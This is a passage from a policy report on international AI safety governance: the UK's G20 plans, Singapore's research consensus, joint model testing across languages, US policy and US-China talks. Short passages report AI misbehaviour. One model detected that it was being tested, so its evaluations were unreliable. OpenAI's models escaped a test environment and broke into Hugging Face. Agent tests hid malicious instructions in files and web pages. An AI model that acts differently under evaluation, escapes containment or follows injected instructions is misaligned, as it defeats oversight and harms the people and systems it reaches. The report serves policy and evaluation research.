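The best guide to their likely content is *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the AI Security Institute on 12 October 2026. The institute argues that capabilities have outgrown several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that some risks now arise during development, before anyone considers releasing the model. It wants to work out best practice with developers, which could later inform formal standards, but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

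The standards will therefore probably be voluntary at first, which makes them easier for Washington to accept. The institute's emphasis on development also fills a gap, since most existing rules concentrate on release. But if the standards are voluntary, the Manchester Compact could repeat the history of the Seoul commitments, with companies publishing good documents and then rewriting them when a rival gets ahead. Avoiding this would depend on governments' willingness to put the standards into domestic law, as Burnham envisages. In his first speech to the UN, in September, he pointed to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common principles through the G20 and then applied them at home.

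### The route through the G20

The comparison with 2008 has some merit, because the G20 brings together the United States, China, the EU, India and Japan, and its members could agree on principles without waiting for a treaty. But banks had already collapsed by the time Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the group, hosted its London summit in 2009. Every government could see the damage, and most had regulators with the power to inspect banks. No AI disaster on that scale has happened, and few governments have any power to inspect a frontier developer.

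The G20 is also in worse condition than it was under Brown. It works by consensus, so any member can block a text. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in South Africa. *Britain’s chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth* (Rogers, 2026) suggests that Burnham may have to rescue the group before he can use it for anything else.

American policy on AI is a further obstacle. In September 2026, a White House official said that the United States would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). G20 ministers met in North Carolina the same week and issued a consensus statement on innovation. Its six themes include pro-innovation policy, skills, intellectual property, supply chains and technical standards for AI, but not safety (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes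 with Consensus Statement*). The Americans have therefore already agreed to discuss standards, which may be why the British are starting there and have not proposed a new institution.

Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, confirms that technical standards will be the first British task at the G20. It lists the difficulties as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from the companies and disagreements within Burnham's government. Time is also a problem, as Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until November 2027. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, expects that the timetable could change considerably.

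One alternative is to begin with a smaller group. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges the UK to advance cooperation among middle powers, meaning influential states other than the United States and China. These states could agree sooner on shared tests and incident reports, and might bargain more effectively as a group for access to models. But they could not slow or inspect the main developers without the United States and China, where those developers are based. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (early December 2026) therefore argues that the UK can lead through the G20 but needs the support of both countries.

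### The claim to be an honest broker

Burnham told reporters in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" on AI, citing its relationships with the EU, the United States and China, and the institute's expertise (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue more narrowly that the institute is well placed to act as a broker in highly technical matters, because it has the talent and belongs to neither AI superpower.

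The United Kingdom's refusal to sign in Paris in 2025 counts against Burnham's claim, though less than it first seems to. The United Kingdom said the text was too weak on governance and security, and later events have made that complaint look more reasonable. But it refused alongside the United States, while China, India and most of Europe signed, which gave other governments some reason to doubt that its decision was independent. It then signed a text in New Delhi with even less about catastrophic risk, which makes its explanation for Paris harder to believe.

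The lack of a law is more damaging. Burnham is asking other governments to ensure that independent experts can check developers' work, but his own institute can do so only when developers invite it. The EU can already demand access to a model by law. Supporters of the British approach can point out that, for most of three years, good relations with developers gave the institute earlier and better access than a regulator would have got, but those relations did not secure such access in September 2026.

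Britain's closeness to Washington both helps and hurts its chances of leading a common framework. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in his UN speech, hours after President Trump told the same assembly that he rejected any global scheme to control AI. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether a country building joint AI defences with their main rival can be an impartial mediator. But American officials might not listen at all to a country with weaker ties to Washington, and the October reversal suggests they still see some value in British tests.

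Other governments may also ask about British links with the companies. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, an official letter on the former prime minister's new job, calls him the "driving force" behind the Bletchley summit. The parliamentary letter on the Hugging Face incident raised a similar concern about Matt Clifford, a former prime ministerial adviser on AI who had taken a global lobbying role. Neither case shows that British tests are biased, but Britain needs the trust of both sides to act as a broker.

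Britain's claim to lead is therefore much stronger on technical grounds than on diplomatic ones. A government can check the institute's methods and rerun its tests without believing that Britain is neutral between the United States and China. A law guaranteeing the institute's access to models would strengthen the claim on both grounds, and Parliament could pass one before the leaders meet in Manchester.

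## Singapore's research consensus and joint testing

Singapore has about six million people and no frontier developer, so leading AI companies could leave its market and lose little. Its government has looked for roles that require neither a large market nor a domestic developer. It has brought American and Chinese scientists together to agree on research priorities, set out in two editions of the Singapore Consensus. It has also helped other governments work out how to test models, through an international network of AI safety institutes that does not include China.

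### How scientists wrote the Consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss a draft by eight scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The scientists had collected proposals from Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* and from the research agendas of companies, governments and academics. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the draft several times.

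*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) presents itself as a synthesis of points on which a diverse group broadly agreed. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Staff from the British, Japanese, Korean and French institutes and the EU's AI Office also took part. All contributed as individuals, so the document does not commit their employers or governments to anything.

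The 2025 edition divides the research into three areas:

- Risk assessment measures how severe and how likely a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities and secure facilities where auditors can examine a model without being able to steal it.
- Development covers ways to specify how a system should behave, build it accordingly and verify that it meets the specification.
- Control means monitoring a system once it is in use and intervening when something goes wrong.

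Song and colleagues leave out policy research, though they acknowledge that technical solutions are "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. This narrow scope probably made agreement easier, because the contributors did not have to settle who should regulate AI or how strictly.

### What changed in 2026

The scientists met again on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and published a new edition in July. Chinese involvement had grown. Five of the 14 steering committee members came from Chinese institutions, compared with two of the eight scientists who drafted the first edition. The contributors included employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, whereas the 2025 list named Chinese universities and laboratories but none of the country's big technology companies. DeepSeek was absent from both lists, and xAI appeared only on the 2025 list.

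Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth research area, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. This area includes faster repair of software vulnerabilities and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which someone might use to make a pathogen. Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, are one reason for the change. The scientists estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous capability that a company keeps behind safeguards today may be freely available within a year.

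The new edition also covers models that undermine their own tests in more depth. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers, found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how well the model's real behaviour matched its developer's intentions. More generally, Bengio and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

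A companion report on AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, is closer to practical advice. It sets out ten principles and compares how jurisdictions including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU approach each one. Under "least privilege", for example, an agent gets only the access it needs for its task. Other principles require that people can trace an agent's actions to an identity and can interrupt the agent. Companies can apply some of these principles with existing tools, but methods for managing groups of interacting agents are much less developed.

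The scientists write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers also need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt good practice. The Consensus's list of research priorities is useful where nobody knows how to make a system safe, but it does little to influence companies that ignore existing methods.

### Sharing safety research with a rival

Both editions compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information on aviation safety. A crash makes passengers nervous about flying in general, so each company benefits if the other's aircraft are safe. Similarly, an AI accident in one country could turn people elsewhere against the technology.

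*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) makes the fuller argument. Bengio co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent support for the Consensus. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The United States gained from sharing them because an accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

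AI safety research is harder to separate from the rest of the field. Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in working with a rival: the research could make everyone's AI more capable, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, illustrates the first danger because it makes models more useful as well as better behaved.

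Verification is one of the areas best suited to cooperation. Two states that agree to limit training runs both need a way to check compliance, and neither will trust a method that the other developed in secret. Bengio and colleagues suggest research on hardware that could prove a company or state was keeping a commitment without revealing its proprietary information. Cooperation still carries some risk here, since one side could hide a back door in equipment that the two build together.

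Tests of whether a model can help build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are poorly suited to joint testing. To write good questions, testers have to know which steps a weapon-maker would find difficult, and sharing the questions could reveal those steps to a rival. The 2026 Consensus nevertheless describes better evaluation of dangerous capabilities, including these, as a shared global interest. Governments could pursue that interest without exposing the difficult steps if they shared general methods and kept the questions secret. Canada's institute has proposed something similar. According to the AI Security Institute's summary of the Canadian paper, evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards.

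### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They differ greatly in capacity. Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists about 30 staff at the Japanese institute, compared with roughly 60 each at the American institute and the EU's AI Office and 200 at the British one.

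At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the name reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also drops "safety", which probably made it easier for the American administration to stay in the network.

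The American government describes its purpose more politically. The US centre takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. China seems unlikely to join on those terms, and they are hard to reconcile with Singapore's efforts to include Chinese scientists.

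In February 2026 the network announced eight areas of agreement on how to evaluate AI, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that evaluators should state their purpose before they begin, explain their methods so that others can repeat the test, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. They had not settled how much information to share or how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and filters around the model. Singapore's institute later wrote a paper on testing whole systems.

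In July the network finished turning some of this into a guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide helps outside evaluators run existing tests that a computer can grade. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, or how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. Those omissions are understandable in a first guide, but they include much of what a government would need to decide whether a frontier model was safe to release. The members plan to work on agents next.

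### Three joint tests

The network had run three joint tests by July 2025. The tests were meant mainly to improve testing methods, so their results are weak evidence about the safety of the models.

| Exercise | Leaders | Models | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading and questions in 14 languages | Scores on one test differed by up to 9.4 points |
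| Second, presented in February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts, with tests in ten languages | Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English |
| Third, published in July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud), United Kingdom (hacking) | Unnamed | Leaks and fraud in nine languages, and 119 hacking tasks | Agents passed fewer than half of the leak and fraud tasks on average |

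The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also names Japan as a leader of the third exercise. The United States did not take part in the second or third exercise, although the testers used American software for some of the hacking tasks.

### Why the same test gives different results

In the first exercise, the three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. Singapore initially measured an accuracy of 89.9%, well below the American result. The institutes then compared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. After correcting these differences, Singapore measured 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network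 of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Singapore's measured error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the test setup had caused more than 60% of the original errors.

The reading test showed a different problem, because the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. Singapore used basic instructions with four worked examples, and the UK used basic instructions with none. The United States asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The scores were 77.5 for Singapore, 73.3 for the UK and 82.7 for the United States.

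These are F1 scores, which combine precision (here, the share of the model's words that belong in the correct answer) with recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave). Suppose the correct answer is a two-word name, and the model replies with a six-word sentence containing it. Precision is 2/6, or 1/3, and recall is 1:

F1 = 2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5

If the tester tells the model to reply with only the name, the score rises from 0.5 to 1, even though the model itself has not changed.

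This matters for any law that relies on test scores. If a law required extra safeguards for models scoring above 80, the American result would trigger them and the other two would not. Nobody could foresee this disagreement from the published margins of error, which were only 0.3 points for the American score and 0.4 for the British one. Those margins do not include the effect of choosing different instructions.

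Requiring identical prompts would not fully solve the problem, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weak. NAAIMES therefore recommends that evaluators always grade answers the same way, but adapt the prompts when they want to measure the most a model can do. That maximum is usually what matters for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker will also try several prompts.

### Languages and graders

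The second exercise tested whether safeguards work in different languages. Singapore's institute ran prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Another AI model graded the answers, and people then checked them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by the human grades, one model responded acceptably 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. The models were weakest against attempts to trick them, and at least one handled only about half of these attempts acceptably in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

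The AI grader was unreliable in some languages, disagreeing with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. They disagreed most often when a model began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model explained what the sample would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader thought it encouraged the test.

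Institutes may also have to change a perfectly translated test to fit local law. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe copyright in a work by T. S. Eliot. Canadian graders noticed that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there.

Vij and colleagues warn that their main results come from a single run per language and that they had few human graders, so small differences between languages mean little. The finding about AI graders is more useful because it gives other institutes a specific reason to have people check a sample of the grades in every language.

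### Testing agents

In the third exercise, the testers gave agents simulated tools, such as email and bank transfers, and watched what they did. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page. One model passed about 46% of the leak and fraud tasks on average, and the other about 23%. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures but cautions that technical failures often made safety hard to judge.

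The Canadian team found that both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. It attributed this to the models being worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe in that language as their abilities improved. Testers who record only whether harm occurred would mistake a model's inability to carry out an instruction for caution.

The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests, giving two open-weight models ten attempts at each task. Faults in the test environment were a bigger problem than a shortage of computation. Doubling the amount of text a model could process hardly improved its success rate, while a search of the records found signs of faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four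 of the ten attempts to fail.

The published account mistakenly swaps two models' results in its list of key findings. The detailed analysis shows that more randomness in a model's word choices lowered Model E's success rate but hardly affected Model F's. The error harms nobody, but it is a good reason to let other institutes check the data before a government relies on it.

The three exercises show that institutes from several countries can work together and find each other's mistakes. But nearly all the models had downloadable weights, so the institutes could test them without the developers' help. The exercises therefore do not show that the network could get access to a new frontier model before its release.

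### Singapore's voluntary frameworks

At home, Singapore relies on advice and free tools, and has no general AI law. It published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, when most companies used AI for narrower tasks such as scoring loan applications. It added a framework for generative AI in 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026.

Under the agent framework, companies should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before using it, and decide which actions need a person's approval. They should also test and monitor the agent, and make sure its users understand what it can do and what they remain responsible for. For example, a company that lets an agent make payments could set a spending limit and require approval for any new recipient. The framework is voluntary, but existing laws still apply if the agent causes harm.

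Singapore also gives companies ways to check their systems. Moonshot, its free testing software, comes with many public tests, and the institutes used it in the joint exercises. A separate starter kit covers applications built on language models, and NAAIMES refers evaluators to it for advice on matching tests to business aims. For instance, a company that uses AI to screen job applicants has to decide whether missing a good candidate is worse than letting through a weak one.

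Singapore's frameworks have had some influence in South-East Asia. In February 2024, digital ministers from ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, issued a guide to AI governance and ethics at a meeting hosted by Singapore. Its advice for companies has the same four parts as Singapore's original framework: internal governance, human involvement in decisions, management of operations, and communication with those affected. ASEAN added an expanded guide on generative AI in 2025. Both guides are voluntary, which suits governments with very different laws and resources. The shared structure is weak evidence of influence on companies, since a ministry can endorse a guide without any company changing its practice.

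### Between Washington and Beijing

Singapore can bring together people from both AI superpowers on safety, which few governments manage. It belongs to the American-founded network, and its Consensus has attracted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba and Huawei. It also backed the September 2026 call for control of frontier models. Singapore has no national AI champion to protect, so it has less reason than most hosts to favour one company's approach.

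Singapore has better access to scientists and companies than to governments. Neither edition of the Consensus lists a contributor employed by a US federal agency. China's participants came mainly from universities, laboratories and companies, although the 2026 list includes a state research academy. Access to scientists is still valuable because American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more with each other than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. But the scientists cannot commit either government to a test or an inspection.

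Singapore's small market is a more serious weakness, because it leaves Singapore unable to enforce demands like the EU's on foreign developers. Singapore also has no frontier developer of its own to regulate. It depends on persuading others that its methods are useful, and it has had some success. Nine other members worked on a guide that points evaluators to Singapore's tools, and Japan brought private security companies to its red-teaming challenge in January 2026.

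Kerry and colleagues argue that like-minded governments can cooperate more deeply than broader groups, which have less in common. Singapore's experience fits this fairly well. The ten-member network compared code and repeated each other's tests, whereas the group that included Chinese scientists agreed on what to study. A joint test with a Chinese laboratory would be a harder and more useful trial of Singapore's position. The participants could use an open-weight model and avoid questions about weapons, so that no government or company would have to reveal secrets.

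## The United States as convener and then opponent

The testing network in which Singapore has been active began as an American project. Until the end of 2024, the United States wrote or hosted several of the frameworks that other governments still use. President Trump's administration has since rejected global governance of AI, though it cooperates on narrower matters where the US government keeps final authority over American companies.

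### The American role up to 2024

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies promised to test models before release with help from independent experts, protect model weights, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September. The Hiroshima code included many of the same measures a month later, so the G7 was partly asking other developers to do what the leading American ones had already accepted.

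President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to share their test results. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The United States also drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which members adopted without a vote in March 2024. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The resolution encourages governments to promote safe and trustworthy AI and to help poorer countries benefit from it. It is not binding and leaves out military uses, which helps explain why nobody objected.

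In August 2024 the American AI safety institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. It was therefore an obvious leader for the international network. The Commerce and State departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, but Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier, so the other members already had reason to doubt that American leadership would last.

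### The argument against global rules

Vice-President Vance announced the change of direction in Paris in February 2025. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, gave the fullest justification a year later in New Delhi. He told the delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

Kratsios thinks the main obstacle to AI's benefits is slow adoption. He argues that developing countries are falling behind, so rules that delay adoption do harm even if no AI system ever misbehaves. Because people's needs differ from place to place, he concludes that governance "must be local". In the United States, he would update existing rules for each sector and use. He expects that international bodies would add bureaucracy and that focusing on speculative risks would protect established companies from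 competition. He also warns that governments could use safety as an excuse for "tyrannical control", and compares AI with nuclear power, whose promise he thinks the world abandoned for decades.

Kratsios's argument about sovereignty is more unusual, because supporters of common rules also appeal to the interests of small states. He says a state is sovereign if it owns and uses the best technology for its own people. He argues that no country can make every component itself, so governments should buy the best ones now while their own companies develop alternatives. He sees joining an international scheme as either an empty gesture or a sacrifice of self-determination.

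Other officials worry more about who would write the rules. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration objected to burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct and Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical" of governance by supranational bodies.

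Trump was blunter at the UN on 22 September 2026, when he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he would watch the technology through the Department of Justice. Trump mainly objects that the danger is exaggerated, so a serious accident might change his mind. It would not necessarily change Kratsios's, because he objects to the institutions themselves.

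### The critics' replies

The argument for local rules holds for many uses of AI. A health ministry usually knows better than an international committee which diagnostic tools its clinics need. But the argument fails for harm that crosses borders, since no local rule in Kenya could have stopped OpenAI's models from escaping their test environment. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, spoke shortly before Trump and asked the countries that lead in AI to share information on emerging safety risks. He also wanted a multilateral framework to manage them. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulation of AI and large technology companies.

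Buyers of American AI may also doubt that it will make them sovereign. Kratsios promised them infrastructure they would own, without "vendor-lock-in". But in a speech at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Helberg described an aim of making American-led systems "the global default", and complained that America's opponents were using dependency as a means of control. A country that owns its data centre still needs replacement chips and newer models, and in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models even from British testers.

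The administration's conduct weakens its warning about centralised control. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump boasted of the government's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and singled out Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration had stalled the release of its Mythos model. Developers in the United States therefore already face strong government control. Officials exercise it case by case, which is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's view that companies need regulatory certainty.

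Kratsios's argument about incumbents is more convincing, because their leaders were among those asking for common rules. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were due to brief the Security Council the day after Trump's speech. But rules could exempt small developers, as Belfield proposes, and still bind the largest.

Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argues that the administration and its allies are almost alone in wanting AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments. She contrasts their position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. However, the United States is less isolated on binding international measures than this suggests. China did not back the September call for control of frontier models either, and most of the governments that did were European.

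### Exports instead of rules

The administration's main offer to other countries is American technology. The American AI Exports Program sells them the "stack", the officials' term for the chips, data centres, models and applications that make up a working AI system. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists several additions to the programme. The Commerce Department will include a partner country's leading AI companies in the package it is sold. A new World Bank fund and several American agencies will help with financing, and volunteers from a branch of the Peace Corps will help public services use the technology.

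The offer is clever because it addresses what most governments at the New Delhi summit wanted. Loans, data centres and engineers are more useful to a poor country than a common threshold for frontier models. American companies also already have a large commercial base. Kratsios said that about a billion people used the leading American platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States, and that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

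The offer does much less for safety. The White House announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, which could make the agents more secure. None of the measures guaranteed buyers safety test results or prompt warnings about dangerous flaws in the models they import. A buyer could ask for both in its contract, and a group of buyers would have a better chance of getting them.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

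The United States also builds coalitions to protect the supply chain behind AI. The State Department launched the main one, Pax Silica, in December 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven initial national signatories and describes the coalition's aim as competing with China. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* notes that India was not in the initial group.

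India did sign the San Francisco Declaration, which Pax Silica partners agreed in November 2026. Combs lists the other signatories as the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, the signatories will identify infrastructure vulnerable to Chinese interference and coordinate its protection. They also promised stronger safeguards for AI technology that could give another state a military or intelligence advantage if stolen or illegally transferred. Working groups will deal with weak points in supply chains. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to join the following week.

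The declaration overlaps with safety frameworks only in calling for better protection against theft, which makes misuse less likely. The signatories agreed on who should have the technology but left open how to test it, so a dangerous model from a trusted American company would be compatible with the declaration.

Chinese state media objected at once. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in Science and Technology Daily, called the group "an exclusive small circle" that was politicising the supply chain. Membership creates a difficulty for Britain, Japan and Singapore, which all want to bring governments together on AI safety, because Beijing can now say that they have joined a coalition against China.

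### Chip export controls

American companies need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. In November 2026, the most capable chip China could buy under such a licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies had got around the controls by renting chips in foreign data centres, and on 16 November the Commerce Department moved to limit this. The new rule took effect three days later and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

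A government could use such licences to spread safety rules, as in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. Biden moved a little in that direction in January 2025 with the "diffusion framework", which capped chip exports to most countries and offered higher caps to governments that accepted American security conditions. Trump's administration repealed it. Kratsios said it had prevented exports and put partners such as India in a second tier.

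The current controls are meant to keep China behind, and a Chinese developer cannot get better chips by making its models safer. The controls may also be becoming less useful in a future bargain. Bessent said there were few Chinese orders for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was many years behind. If he is right about the orders, offering more H200s would do little to secure Chinese cooperation on safety. Offering a better chip might, but Trump has refused to sell one.

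### Voluntary testing before release

The American institute survived the change of president, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it more emphasis on national security and competition. CAISI tests models through voluntary agreements with developers. It also examines foreign models, and in September 2025 it reported that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much easier to hijack than those built on American models.

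In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models before their public release, so that it could check them for cybersecurity and national security risks. This is in effect pre-deployment testing, although the administration dislikes the vocabulary of AI safety. Compliance is voluntary, but a developer would be unwise to ignore the order, because the same government buys AI systems, licenses exports and can keep a model off the market for weeks, as it did with one of Anthropic's.

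Such a system can work quickly and protect secrets, but outsiders cannot tell what standard a model had to meet, or whether officials held it back for safety, security or political reasons. Other governments have no right to the results and cannot assume that the reviewers looked for dangers that matter more abroad, such as safeguards that fail in other languages.

### Talks with China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump has gone further toward cooperation on AI in his meetings with Xi than his speeches suggest.

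| Meeting in 2026 | Outcome for AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | New channels for consultation, some covering science and technology |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Agreement in principle on "minimum guardrails" and on human involvement in military decisions |
| Miami, December | Planned during the G20 summit |

Specialists were unsure how much the Beijing channels would achieve, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Officials then discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. The Washington summit followed within a week.

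The two governments announced its results in nearly identical words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But the White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for all artificial intelligence, while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House had said both sides agreed to use Trump's term. The difference is harmless as long as everyone knows that the texts cover ordinary AI as well as systems far more capable than people. It could cause trouble in a binding agreement, where the definition would determine which incidents a government had to report.

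The incident channel, which some people have compared to the Cold War telephone line between Washington and Moscow, is the more practical result, but diplomats have left its most important details open. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November neither side had announced who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an American model broke into a Chinese company's systems, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Washington would have to decide within hours whether to admit it. An early warning could prevent Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack but would also reveal a weakness to a rival.

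This is a good reason for Washington and Beijing to practise on minor cases. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that they need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. The analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) likewise valued the summit mainly for its working groups, since it brought no major breakthrough.

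Bessent raised expectations again on 10 November, when he said that the United States and China expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen nine days later, Trump and Xi agreed that it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails. Trump admitted that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, and said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports both remarks.

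The military agreement is also unclear. Bessent first said that people should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A defence system that shoots down incoming drones by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither version includes a way to verify compliance, which would be difficult because an army can change its software without outsiders noticing.

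Even so, these talks matter more than most declarations with more signatories, because they involve the two governments with authority over nearly all the leading developers. They also show that Trump's hostility to international bodies does not extend to every agreement with a rival. Bessent sees no contradiction between cooperating on a few dangers and competing on everything else, and the United States and the Soviet Union did much the same with nuclear weapons.

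### Federal and state law

Since Trump revoked Biden's order, federal oversight of frontier models has relied mostly on requests, contracts and export controls. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the administration wanted to help Congress write a national framework. He named children, censorship, intellectual property, workers and communities as its concerns, and did not mention weapons or loss of control.

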